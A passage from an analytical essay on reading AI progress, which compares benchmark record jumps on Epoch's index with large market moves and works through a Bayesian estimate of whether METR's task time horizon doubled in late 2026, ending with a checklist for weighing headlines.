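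The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Many models have scores on several of them, so Epoch AI can work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others and put all the models on one scale. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

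A point on this scale has no natural meaning, and a typical leading model's score is uncertain by about three points either way. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including the two that led the index in November, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

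Tier 4 is the hardest of FrontierMath's four tiers. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of it, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. In June Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original 48 problems. If none of those 18 was removed, the same answers would have earned at least 44% on the new version, so most of the jump to 98% must still be real.

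OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, but this access doesn't appear to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* showed that the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and only 25% of those it had. The greater limitation now is that a test can't measure the next advance when the best model already scores 98% on it.

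A headline score can also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Big advances and big price moves

If large price moves are good evidence of large advances, the two should often coincide. A simple way to check this is to choose the advances without looking at prices, choose the price moves without looking at test scores, and then compare their dates.

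The capability list contains the five releases since January 2024 that raised the record on Epoch's index the most. The market list contains AI-linked episodes in which listed companies gained or lost at least $500 billion in market value within about a week. No standard register of such moves exists, so the market list depends on press coverage and may have gaps. Two results from autumn 2026 are on neither list, but the table includes them because they were major technical achievements.

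| Date | Event | List | Measured gain | Price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini | Capability | +6.6 points | Nvidia +1.9% |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Capability | +6.0 points | Nvidia −1.2% |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, a week after release | Market | None; 3.0 points below the record | Nvidia −17.0% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Capability | +2.5 points | Nvidia +0.8% |
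| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Capability | +2.8 points | Nvidia −2.8% |
| From 28 January 2026 | Software selloff, including the February falls after Anthropic's plug-ins | Market | None from the plug-ins | About −$1 trillion |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Capability | +3.2 points | Nvidia up over 4% the next day |
| 16–17 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Market | None; 5.2 points below the record | S&P 500 −1.5% |
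| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 | Neither | 38% to 98% in six months | Developer not listed |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | Neither | One famous conjecture | Developer not listed |
| 23 November 2026 | Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia | Market | None | Nvidia +31.5% |
| 25 November to 3 December 2026 | Anthropic's rise after its listing | Market | Unclear | Anthropic +46% |

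The capability and market lists have no event in common. The two biggest gains on Epoch's index came with o1-preview and o1, and Nvidia's shares moved less than 2% on either release day. With daily noise of 3%, a move would need to exceed 5.9% to be statistically significant. Nvidia rose about 8% the day before o1-preview came out, after Huang talked about demand for its chips at a conference.

R1 caused the first big fall on the market list, but it only roughly matched an ability that OpenAI had first shown with o1-preview four months earlier. Before the fall, Nvidia's shares rose by about 2% on the first trading day after R1's release.

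These are raw returns, and some of the dates are debatable. Epoch dates o1 to 17 December, for example, but ChatGPT subscribers had been using it since the 5th. DeepSeek released V4 the day after GPT-5.5 Pro, so either model, or neither, could have caused Nvidia's gain that day. Nvidia may also be the wrong company to watch when Google releases a model trained on its own chips. Alphabet's shares slipped 0.3% on the day of Gemini 3 Pro's release and rose 3% the next.

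(For the two autumn results, OpenAI had no listed shares. Moves in Microsoft's or Nvidia's shares would need a proper event study to interpret.)

This comparison is only illustrative. Epoch's data end on 1 September 2026, so only three of the market episodes could have matched a jump in the index. Five jumps and three episodes scattered at random over the 139 weeks from January 2024 would coincide only 0.1 times on average, so we would expect no matches if the two were unrelated. A strong connection should have produced at least one match, but a comparison of extremes would miss a weak one, such as the average gain of 1.7% that Borri and colleagues found around frontier releases.

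The capability list also depends on the measure used. Only the two o1 jumps stand out, since the next few differ by less than the error in the scores. If we count only open-weight models, R1 raised the record by 6.6 points and K3 by 5.3, the two largest such jumps in Epoch's data since the start of 2024. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the measured capability of the best models anyone could get without paying a leading American developer. That fits the cost and competition explanations of the two falls quite well. But we found this pattern after looking at the prices, so it needs testing on the next few open-weight releases before anyone relies on it.

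### Combining four signals

No single signal settles much, so it's natural to combine several. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the prior odds (the odds before any of the signals arrive) by each signal's likelihood ratio. One example is the question of whether the length of task that leading models complete unaided at least doubled in the six months to late November 2026, measured at METR's 50% level on the kinds of task METR uses.

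We take the prior from the trend. If the horizon doubles every d months, it should double 6/d times in six months. METR's original plot implied a doubling time of about four months, which gives 1.5 doublings. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which gives only 0.86.

Progress is uneven because it arrives with particular models. Suppose the actual number of doublings varies around the expected number with a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance of at least one doubling is then 80% at the faster rate and 41% at the slower one. Giving the faster rate three quarters of the weight, because it is more recent:

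Prior probability: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 41% = 70%  
Prior odds: 70 / 30 = 2.33

Trends can mislead, so the 70% figure is uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra used the long-run trend, adjusted slightly upwards, to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for the best model measured in January. A working week of about 40 hours would be at the top of Cotra's forecast range.

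Now suppose four signals arrive. The probabilities are judgments, not measurements:

| Signal | Probability if the horizon doubled | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sector's shares plunge after an AI launch | 34% | 26% | 1.31 |
| A large company attributes a layoff to AI | 52% | 48% | 1.08 |
| A chief executive says AI progress is speeding up | 74% | 66% | 1.12 |
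| An outside evaluator reports that the horizon has more than doubled | 80% | 20% | 4.00 |

The repricing gets a low ratio because shares also fell sharply in February 2026, after products that contained little that was new. The layoff's ratio is even lower because layoffs lag behind the technology, so a layoff this autumn is little evidence of progress since May. In most quarters, executives say that progress is speeding up, whether or not it is.

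The evaluation should get a much higher ratio, though not an enormous one. METR's readings became unreliable when models reached the longest tasks, and readings from different task suites can be hard to compare. The developer can also have some influence. Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) published in November, although METR approved the final text. But growth rates are the most robust part of METR's data, and its staff have no obvious incentive to exaggerate them.

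If the signals are independent, we can simply multiply:

Final odds: 2.33 × 1.31 × 1.08 × 1.12 × 4.00 = 14.8  
Final probability: 14.8 / 15.8 = 94%

The evaluation does most of the work. With the evaluation alone, the answer is 90%. With the three headlines alone, it is 79%.

The prior also affects the final estimate more than the headlines do. Someone who trusted only the slower trend would start at 41% and reach 73% after the evaluation, while someone who trusted only the faster one would go from 80% to 94%. The trend therefore deserves more time than adjusting the ratio for a selloff.

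### When the signals share a cause

The multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the horizon doubled, seeing one signal doesn't change the probability of seeing the others. Headlines clearly break this assumption, because when AI dominates the financial news, traders become nervous, companies find AI a convenient explanation for layoffs, and analysts ask every chief executive about it.

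Suppose AI dominates the news 60% of the time if the horizon has doubled and 40% of the time if it hasn't, and that the three headlines depend only on the news:

| Signal | Probability if AI dominates the news | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sector repricing | 50% | 10% |
| Layoff attribution | 60% | 40% |
| Executive's remark | 90% | 50% |

These figures produce exactly the likelihood ratios used above. For example, the chance of a repricing if the horizon doubled is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. But the chance of seeing all three headlines together is now:

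If the horizon doubled: 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.170  
If it didn't: 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.120  
Joint likelihood ratio: 0.170 / 0.120 = 1.42

Multiplying the three separate ratios gave 1.59, but the joint ratio can never exceed 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, however many such headlines appear. This is because the headlines are evidence only that AI dominates the news.

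The headlines may also be reactions to the evaluation. METR's finding about Anthropic in early November made news, and an executive who then says that progress is speeding up may only be repeating it. If all three headlines appeared because of the evaluation, they add no further evidence, and the combined ratio is 4.

| Evidence | Treated as independent | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Three headlines | 79% | 77% |
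| Three headlines and the evaluation | 94% | 93% |
| The same, if the headlines were reactions to the evaluation | 94% | 90% |
| Ten sector repricings and no evaluation | 97% | 78% |

With only three weak headlines, dependence between them makes little difference because they provide little evidence to begin with. In the worst of these cases, accounting for it raises the remaining doubt from about 6% to 10%. The risk of overconfidence is greater for someone who follows the news closely. A reader who treated ten selloffs in one nervous month as independent would go from 70% to 97% confidence, when the evidence supports only 78%.

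Evaluations can share a weakness too. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train models on such tasks. If models improved only at those tasks, both measures would rise, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations that AI has become better at work in general.

The actual readings are consistent with the calculation. In the spring of 2026 the best models were approaching 16 hours, the limit of what METR could then measure reliably. If they were at 16 hours and a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose 2.5-fold in about six months. This is a rough check because the two readings come from different task suites. It also uses the same evaluation that the calculation already includes, so it shouldn't raise the probability further.

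### A checklist for the next headline

1. State the claim about AI capability that the headline is supposed to support, precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Look for a direct test of that claim, such as an outside evaluation or a result that anyone can check. If there is a good one, rely on it more than on the headline.
3. Find out when the news first became public. If the price moved much later, ask what else investors learned in between.
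4. For a price move, subtract the market's return and compare the rest with the share's normal daily noise.
5. List the other explanations, and write down which companies should gain or lose under each before looking at the returns.
6. For a statement, ask what it would cost the speaker if it were false, and whether it concerns a result or a forecast.
7. Estimate how likely the same headline would be if the claim were false. If it would be almost as likely, stop there.
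8. Otherwise, start from the measured trend and multiply by the likelihood ratio, counting signals with a common cause only once.
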